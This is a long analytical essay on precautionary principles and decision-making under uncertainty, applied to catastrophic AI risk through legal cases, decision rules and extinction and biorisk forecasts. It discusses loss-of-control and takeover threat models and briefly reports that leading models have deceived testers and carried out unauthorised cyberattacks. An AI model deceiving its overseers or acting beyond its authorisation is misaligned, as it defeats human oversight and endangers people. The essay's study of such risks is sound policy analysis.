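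In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it calls for measures even if science has not fully established "some cause and effect relationships". The word "some" suggests that other links in the chain need firmer support, though the statement doesn't specify which. The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the encyclopedia, the proponent doesn't have to prove absolute safety and only has to meet some threshold, but the statement doesn't specify that threshold.

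The European Commission's communication of February 2000 requires, at minimum, that a preliminary and objective scientific evaluation give reasonable grounds for concern about dangerous effects before precaution applies.

Suppose an untested chemical resembles a known carcinogen. Under the Rio text, a government could not postpone a cheap restriction merely because the danger was unproven. The Wingspread group would want the restriction now and would make the manufacturer show that the chemical is safe. The Commission would first want a scientist to judge whether the resemblance suggests a real danger.

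### Conceivable and real possibilities

The level of knowledge needed for precaution is hard to define as a probability, because precautionary principles are mainly for cases where people lack probabilities or don't even know all the possible outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who writes about climate uncertainty, argues that a plausible precautionary principle still needs some threshold at which a harm counts as a real possibility. Without one, people could demand precautions against any disaster they can imagine.

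A danger is conceivable if someone can describe it without contradiction, which is a very low bar. Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, suggests comparing the description with what scientists already know. They may be able to show that the danger is consistent with their knowledge, for example by running a sound physical model in which an ice sheet collapses, or that it is inconsistent. Often they have shown neither, and these are the difficult cases. A government that acts only on possibilities scientists have verified will miss dangers that nobody has modelled, but if it acts on everything they haven't refuted, it will spend much of its time on invented dangers, because inventing one takes much less work than refuting it.

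David Resnik, another philosopher, would ask whether there are scientific arguments for the threat. The encyclopedia lists some of his criteria for judging them, including coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and precision. He separates plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. Regulators can therefore use the criteria to discuss a threat when they have no probability estimates. But the criteria can conflict. The hypothesis that an AI system will seize power from people does much better on coherence than on precedent, and the list includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

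### When to reason from the worst case

Some philosophers express precaution as a decision rule called maximin, under which people choose the option with the best worst case. Maximin requires no probabilities, unlike expected-value reasoning, which weights each outcome by its probability. But it can also lead to silly choices. Suppose one option yields 7 in a good scenario and 6 in a bad one, while another yields 15 in the good scenario and 5 in the bad one. Someone following maximin would choose the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Hardly anyone would agree with that choice if the good scenario were 99% likely.

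Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, therefore restricts the rule. Borrowing from John Rawls, he would use maximin only where four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities, or people can do so only very insecurely;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
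- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. His conditions are sensible, but the last one assumes that someone has already separated credible threats from incredible ones, so we cannot use his rule to separate them. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because many people care a great deal about the medicines or wealth they expect from it.

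Cautious people can also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. A chemical treatment might save it, might be unnecessary, or might not work, and it would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Two cautious rules, neither of which uses probabilities, then lead to different choices. Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst result. That option is leaving the lake alone, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway. Minimax regret means choosing the option that could fall least short of the best choice in hindsight. That option is treating the lake, which could fall short by 5, while leaving it alone could fall short by 7.

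### Antibiotics in animal feed

European judges have tried to distinguish real risks from conjecture. On 17 December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, though nobody had proved the link. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin.

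Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic on people. The official scientific committee concluded that Denmark's data did not justify the ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Council banned the drug anyway, and Pfizer sued.

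The Court of First Instance upheld the Council's ban in September 2002. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a preventive measure requires a real risk, meaning some probability that the harm will occur. Governments may not aim for zero risk. The judges did not require conclusive evidence but ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", in a passage that Segnana quotes. Scientists must assess the risk as thoroughly as they can in the time available. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, and they must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality if they depart from their scientific advisers' opinion.

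The ruling gives opponents of AI regulation less support than the words "purely hypothetical" might suggest. The judges upheld the ban on virginiamycin although the official committee thought the evidence insufficient. The ban rested on more than conjecture because researchers had studied the mechanism, and the judges cited three studies that supported a link, though none settled the matter. They also upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, on which the committee had given no specific opinion, because there was enough research on related antibiotics. They gave weight, too, to the fact that antibiotic resistance is very hard to reverse.

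The limit has some force. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* on novel foods repeated it. In November 2002, the Court of First Instance annulled the European Commission's decisions against some appetite suppressants. The Commission had relied on exactly the same data as in 1996, when it had allowed the drugs to stay on sale, and its view of acceptable risk had not changed. A government may act on incomplete evidence, but it needs a reason to reverse an earlier decision.

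### Improbable catastrophes in American environmental reviews

From 1986, a US rule on environmental impact statements, 40 CFR 1502.22, dealt expressly with improbable catastrophes. Federal agencies write these statements before they approve major projects. An earlier version of the rule had required a "worst case analysis" wherever important information was missing. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body responsible for the rule, dropped this requirement because it thought such analyses encouraged endless speculation.

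Under the new rule, an agency had to obtain missing information if it was essential to the decision and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get it, it had to state what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible impacts using generally accepted methods. These impacts included improbable catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on pure conjecture and stayed within reason.

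Class 9 reactor accidents would probably have met this threshold, since the 1975 study of meltdowns supplied credible evidence about how they could happen. But an agency that found a small chance of catastrophe only had to write about it, and could then approve the project.

The rule is no longer in force. The Council moved it to section 1502.21 in 2020, then withdrew all its environmental review regulations in April 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures.

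### Birch's bar for animal sentience

Words like "credible" and "conjecture" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a more exact standard for deciding whether the law should protect animals such as crabs and octopuses when nobody can prove that they feel anything. Under his proposal, animal protection law should cover a whole order of animals (a broad biological group, such as the one containing crabs, lobsters and shrimps) once researchers have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of that order. The finding must be statistically significant and come from experiments that meet normal scientific standards. One such indicator would be an injured animal giving up something it values to get a painkiller.

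Birch demands very little evidence, since one good result for one species can bring thousands of others under the law. But that evidence must meet ordinary scientific standards, and biologists don't have to pretend to be sure. Because he states his threshold explicitly, critics can challenge it specifically, for instance by asking for three indicators instead of one. When Birch later led a review for the British government, his team used eight criteria and graded its confidence by how many of them a group of animals met. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 now covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses.

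The approach depends on agreement about the indicators. Biologists could draw on a large body of work on pain in mammals. Someone who wanted a similar bar for catastrophic AI would have to persuade others that a laboratory result, such as a model deceiving its testers, is a sign of catastrophe and not just of a badly built product.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attacks a strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). This form requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation also creates possible risks. A government that keeps a new drug off the market may spare some patients its side effects but leave others to die of the disease. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and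 not regulating, so it gives no guidance.

This is a good objection to the version that Sunstein describes. It also works against a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. If every option has such a probability, no options are left. Randall answers that most precautionary principles apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. That is true of the Rio text but less clearly so of the Wingspread text.

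Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial because he thinks everybody already accepts that a government can act without certainty. But the encyclopedia cites many historical cases in which people argued against regulation on the grounds that there was no irrefutable proof. NetChoice came close to this argument when it complained that SB 1047 had "no real-world examples" behind it.

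Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, gives the most useful reply to the charge of paralysis. He requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A version of the precautionary principle is consistent if it does not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency then requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find the right version, one picks a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as the harm, and sets the knowledge required before acting as low as possible while keeping the advice consistent.

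For example, suppose the target is that no event kills more than a million people, and the proposed precaution is to ban the most capable AI models. If a danger only has to be conceivable, the principle supports the ban because a model might help someone start a pandemic, but also opposes it because a model might help scientists stop one. The required level of knowledge must therefore rise until only one of these possibilities meets it. If the evidence for both is equally good, no level will work, and the government has to look for a different precaution, such as letting scientists keep using the models while restricting what the public can ask them about pathogens.

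Steel's method makes the required evidence depend on what can be said against the precaution. It also explains why a burdensome remedy tends to need more evidence than an easy one, because the more a measure disrupts, the easier it is to describe a disaster it might cause.

Sunstein proposes his own repair, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, emphasise that he accepts precaution where people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign probabilities to it. He then favours a large margin of safety, demands less evidence that the harm is probable, and wants regulators to achieve their aims by the cheapest means. Limiting the principle to potentially catastrophic risks prevents minor ones from triggering it, but doesn't settle how good the evidence must be before a risk counts as potentially catastrophic. Sunstein therefore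 still needs something like the judges' rule against conjecture.

### The argument from ruin

In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors gave a mathematical reason to treat ruin, a total loss from which nobody recovers, differently from other harms. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. The activity's earlier benefits don't offset ruin, because they are lost too.

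They would therefore apply precaution only to harms that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone, and in those cases they would put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. They thought genetically modified crops qualified because altered genes can spread, but nuclear power did not because the damage from an accident stays largely local.

The calculation assumes that *p* stays above some fixed level. If people learn from experience and the risk halves every year, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total risk over all future years never exceeds 2 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that *p* is greater than zero. Critics of the paper's conclusion about crops say that there is no good evidence the crops could cause global ruin, and that ordinary plant breeding also rearranges genes in untested ways. The mathematics shows why even a tiny risk of ruin would matter if it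 were real and persistent, but people still need evidence that it is.

### Extinction through loss of control

Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, apply the precautionary principle to the fear that a very capable AI system will escape human control and cause human extinction. They argue that international law obliges states to regulate against this threat. They concede that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, but think it meets the Rio threshold because many leading experts are increasingly worried. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. They also quote an ambassador from Vanuatu, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

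The ambassador's point is a strong objection to demanding conclusive proof. The survey is weaker support because it records how many researchers believe that something could happen, but not their reasons. The table gives a rough assessment of this threat under each test.

| Test | What decides the matter | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Whether the damage is serious or irreversible | Applies, if it extends beyond the environment |
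| Wingspread statement | Whether developers can show that their systems are safe | Applies, and developers would struggle to meet it |
| Pfizer judgment | Whether a scientific assessment supports more than conjecture | Doubtful |
| 40 CFR 1502.22 | Whether credible science supports an analysis of the pathway | Some steps would pass |
| Gardiner's conditions | Whether people care little about the gains they would forgo | Probably fails |
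| A bar like Birch's | Whether a sound experiment has found an agreed warning sign | Unclear, because nobody has agreed on the signs |
| Sunstein's principle | Whether the harm is catastrophic and its probability unknown | Applies, by the cheapest means |
| Steel's proportionality | Whether the same evidence would also condemn the remedy | Depends on the remedy |
| Ruin argument | Whether the harm is total, irreversible and able to spread | Applies, if the risk is above zero |

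Precaution applies under the tests that look mainly at the size of the harm, but less clearly under those that look mainly at the evidence. The Pfizer judgment, which concerned the antibiotic virginiamycin, is the most informative comparison. Researchers have seen some steps towards a loss of control, since leading models have deceived people in tests and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The case against virginiamycin was similarly incomplete, but doctors already knew what happens when an antibiotic stops working, whereas nobody has seen an AI system keep control of anything important against determined human opposition. A court that followed the judgment could reasonably accept the observed behaviour as grounds for some precautions and still regard extinction as conjecture.

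Druzin and colleagues rely on a more lenient test from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the tribunal found that states must take precautions where the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Observed deception in AI models might well meet that test. It is unclear whether the test binds states on AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that some authorities confine the precautionary principle to the environment, and that in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof.

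They nevertheless favour reversing it, and think governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. This goes well beyond what most of the tests would support. Nobody fully understands the effects of any important technology before people use it, so the condition amounts to a ban with no foreseeable end. The ban also does badly on Steel's consistency test. If experts' alarm about AI is enough to justify it, similar alarm about pandemics that AI might help prevent would also be enough to reject it.

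## Small probabilities, unknown probabilities and very large losses

A ban on AI products until people understand all their effects would cost a great deal, and its defenders need to weigh that cost against a disaster that may be very unlikely. The usual way is to compare expected losses, which are the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A government that cared only about averages would pay up to that amount to remove the danger completely, and up to $50 million a year for a measure that halved it. A government that dreads one huge loss more than many small ones with the same total would pay more.

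This is easy when people know the probability. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate that a large asteroid has about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. That estimate is based on evidence, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones.

For most of the AI risks in this debate, people disagree about the probability itself, and many of the published estimates are not especially small. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 100, the expected yearly loss is either $1 million or $10 billion, and a minister cannot tell from the calculation which adviser to believe.

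### When the safety argument may be wrong

Someone who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has assumed that the calculation contains no serious mistake. Ord and colleagues make the assumption explicit. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed.

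Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two probabilities shows that a possible flaw contributes a risk of one in a million. This accounts for nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

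The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments can fail in their calculations, in their model of the situation or in the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

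Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An influential safety analysis of a collider at Brookhaven in New York put one such risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far greater than the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers would see a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets perished. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not make the danger look larger.

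Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the black-hole risk at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A physical argument can imply a probability that small, but nobody should be that sure of the conclusion, because no human argument is that reliable.

If an argument that a catastrophe is improbable may be flawed, the remedy is to find other arguments that would not fail for the same reason. Physicists argued that any black holes created by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have created some that destroyed the old, dense stars astronomers still observe. The black holes would be dangerous only if both arguments were wrong.

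The formula applies to a developer's claim that its model is safe. Suppose the developer estimates from its tests that there is a one-in-a-million chance the model will enable a mass-casualty attack. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack if they missed one, the total probability of an attack is about 51 in a million. Running the same tests again would hardly change this number, but a different kind of test could.

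The formula raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones, though, so it does not show that AI is dangerous. It is as much of a problem for someone who is 99.9% sure of doom, and it barely affects an estimate of 10%. It also needs two inputs that nobody can measure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what P(X|not A) was for the Geneva collider. They use the formula in reverse, to show what someone would have to believe. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone relying on a figure that low should have to defend it.

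### Fat tails

The trillion-dollar example has a single possible disaster with a fixed loss. Real dangers could cause different amounts of damage, so the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 billion loss, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, and so on. Each possible loss adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit if the list never ends. If the probability instead falls a hundredfold at each step, the possible losses add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 million. A distribution like the first, in which extreme outcomes stay relatively likely, has a fat tail.

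In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy faces this problem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can produce a fat tail even when each individual model has a thin one. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He concluded that the expected harm was infinite, and so was the amount people should be willing to pay to avoid it, a result he called the dismal theorem.

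William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing everything has no limit. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that a society would give up nearly all it has to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin, which no society does. If there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be, the result is no longer infinite. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed in practice, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where an economist sets it.

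Weitzman and Nordhaus each make a point that applies to AI. Weitzman's reasoning explains why a short record of modest incidents is weak evidence of the expected loss, most of which may come from events larger than any so far. Nordhaus, in reply, warns against basing policy on the far end of a tail, where there are no data and the modeller's assumptions determine the result.

### Whether a probability can be too small to matter

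Regulators often ignore very small risks, and a well-known American precedent for this is the Supreme Court's Benzene case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to judge risks between the two, and allowed it to act without scientific certainty and to make cautious assumptions. The agency then estimated the risk in numbers and imposed the same limit in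 1987.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that it can be rational to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. He puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion, but accepts that other people may reasonably choose a different one. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within the next day.

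Monton's main reason is that the alternative seems absurd. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed, an unarmed man asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the man can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If Pascal ignores probabilities below some threshold, he can keep his wallet.

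Thresholds have a serious problem of their own, which the philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson set out in 2020. Whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how people divide it up. If a country drank a billion of Stevens's glasses of water a day, a one-in-a-billion risk of death from each glass would kill about one person a day on average. A regulator who looked at each glass separately would ignore those deaths. The regulator could add the risks together first, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that ordinary decision-makers lack the information to do that.

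The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that Monton finds absurd. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million looks better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion looks better still. If a large enough gain can always make up for a slightly smaller chance, then after enough steps a minute chance of saving an astronomical number of lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some step no gain, however large, would make up for a very slight drop in probability. Wilkinson thinks this is harder to believe than the conclusion.

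Ord and colleagues offer a more practical solution in their reply to critics who said their argument would prohibit even dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two expected losses cancel. Pascal could give a similar reply, since he has no good reason to think that paying the mugger is more likely to bring the reward than refusing. The reply may not work perfectly for him, because the mugger's promise is arguably a very slight reason to believe him. But it explains why a plausible mechanism matters more to policy than an exact threshold does. Resnik's criteria for plausibility serve the same purpose without numbers.

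*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, argues that comparing worries about AI with Pascal's mugging is beside the point, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but the real disagreement is about whether those claims deserve any weight.

### The dispute over forecasts of extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

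Forecasts also varied widely within each group. According to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave figures that were hard to tell from zero on the published graph. Participants had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

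Whether a risk exceeds a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. A government applying Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore the risk in each year but take the total seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates like these cannot guide policy, because a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic and none of them works here.

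The forecaster could point to a reference class, which is a group of similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since there is never one clearly correct choice.

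A forecaster with a reliable theory could calculate the probability without past cases. Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works partly because the physics is well understood. We have no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is unreliable and doesn't cover loss of control.

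Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's good record is nearly worthless as evidence about rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second is a much worse guide to rare disasters, but under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first score better. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* points out that people still being alive in 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast of extinction. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the lower estimate.

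Later results from the tournament support this part of their case. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who did well on those questions were no more likely to give high estimates of long-run risk than low ones. The results also count against assuming that forecasters exaggerate anything to do with AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Being wrong about capabilities is different from being wrong about extinction, but the experts' smaller error on AI progress is relevant to anyone who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their general record.

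The way a question is asked may matter as much as who answers it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader asked whether the format might have distorted the experts' figures too. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could matter.

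Some people who work on forecasting reject Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. They point out that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" has also made a forecast, only a vaguer one. Governments have to act on many questions that lack a clear reference class, such as whether a war will turn nuclear. Numbers also make it easier to see where two people disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, while a worried colleague gives 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic should revise a great deal and the colleague hardly at all. Forecasts can also do well on events that seem unique. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February.

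The Ukrainian example shows that forecasters can make good use of evidence that arrives week by week, such as troop movements. It doesn't show that they can forecast well when an event is decades away and there is no such evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer milestones. The reply about vague words is better, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the related point that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The figures from 2022 are too weak to support a cost-benefit calculation, so a legislature that multiplied 3% by the value of eight billion lives would mislead itself. They are also too weak to show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

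Another objection from Narayanan and Kapoor also applies to Ord and colleagues. Careful forecasters adjust their estimates for the chance that their own model is wrong, but no model can supply that adjustment, so the result is always partly a guess. The objection is correct, but leaving out the adjustment means assuming that the model has no chance of being wrong, which is surely false.

### Forecasts tied to a named capability

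Forecasters have a better basis for estimating how much a specific capability would change a specific risk. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. They then answered again, assuming various levels of AI skill. Their median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

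If those figures were right, the expected toll from epidemics of this size would rise from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. The study's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. Under the first, developers would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against users who try to get around their safeguards. Under the second, governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These estimates are much more useful to a legislator than a single figure for extinction because they are tied to a specific harm, capability and set of measures. But they are evidence only for those measures, which included neither a compute report nor a test before release.

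The condition behind the 1.5% was soon met. Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025.

A later experiment pointed the other way. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 LLMs. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with LLMs would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists made the least accurate predictions and superforecasters the most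 accurate.

When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore revised their estimates in a sensible direction and by a moderate amount, which Narayanan and Kapoor say cannot be done with forecasts of extinction. The estimates were still imprecise, since the middle half of those made before the results came in ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two studies also suggest that experts had read too much into a written test, because o3 matched virologists on it while models of about the same date gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work.

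Another approach is to estimate each part of the risk separately, so that critics can dispute one part at a time. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for attacks by lone individuals. His model has six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. He assumes that AI has enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and has also helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a smaller increase, to 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year.

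Righetti's 90% range for the higher death toll runs from 1,200 to 305,000, wide enough for a skeptic to cite against the whole exercise. The model still shows where the uncertainty comes from. Terrorists who want to start an epidemic are so rare that nobody can measure how many would try, and even the best laboratory trial will not reveal that number.

### Choosing when the probability is only a range

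Suppose, then, that a government can say only that the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A proposed measure would remove the danger and costs $200 million a year. At the low end of the range it saves an expected $10 million, and at the high end $1 billion. Theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- Truman Bewley's rule is to keep things as they are unless the change is better at every probability in the range. The government rejects the measure.
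- Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule is to judge each option by its worst expected result. Doing nothing could cost an expected $1 billion and the measure costs $200 million, so the government adopts it.
- Leonid Hurwicz's approach, applied to a range, is to take a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. The government adopts the measure if it gives the worst result a weight above about 19%.
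- Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best at some probability in the range. Both options pass, and the government needs some other reason to choose between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to Bewley's rule when they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Bewley's rule protects people from burdensome measures based on poorly supported estimates. But it also puts the whole burden of proof on whoever wants a change, so a government that followed it would not act on a danger until even the most optimistic credible estimate justified acting. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the opposite weakness because it always bases the decision on the most pessimistic credible estimate.

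A government could instead average the estimates, but the method of averaging matters when they differ this much. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ordinary average of those two numbers is about 0.5%, almost entirely because of the higher one. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 0.07%, because it gives a tenfold difference the same weight in either direction.

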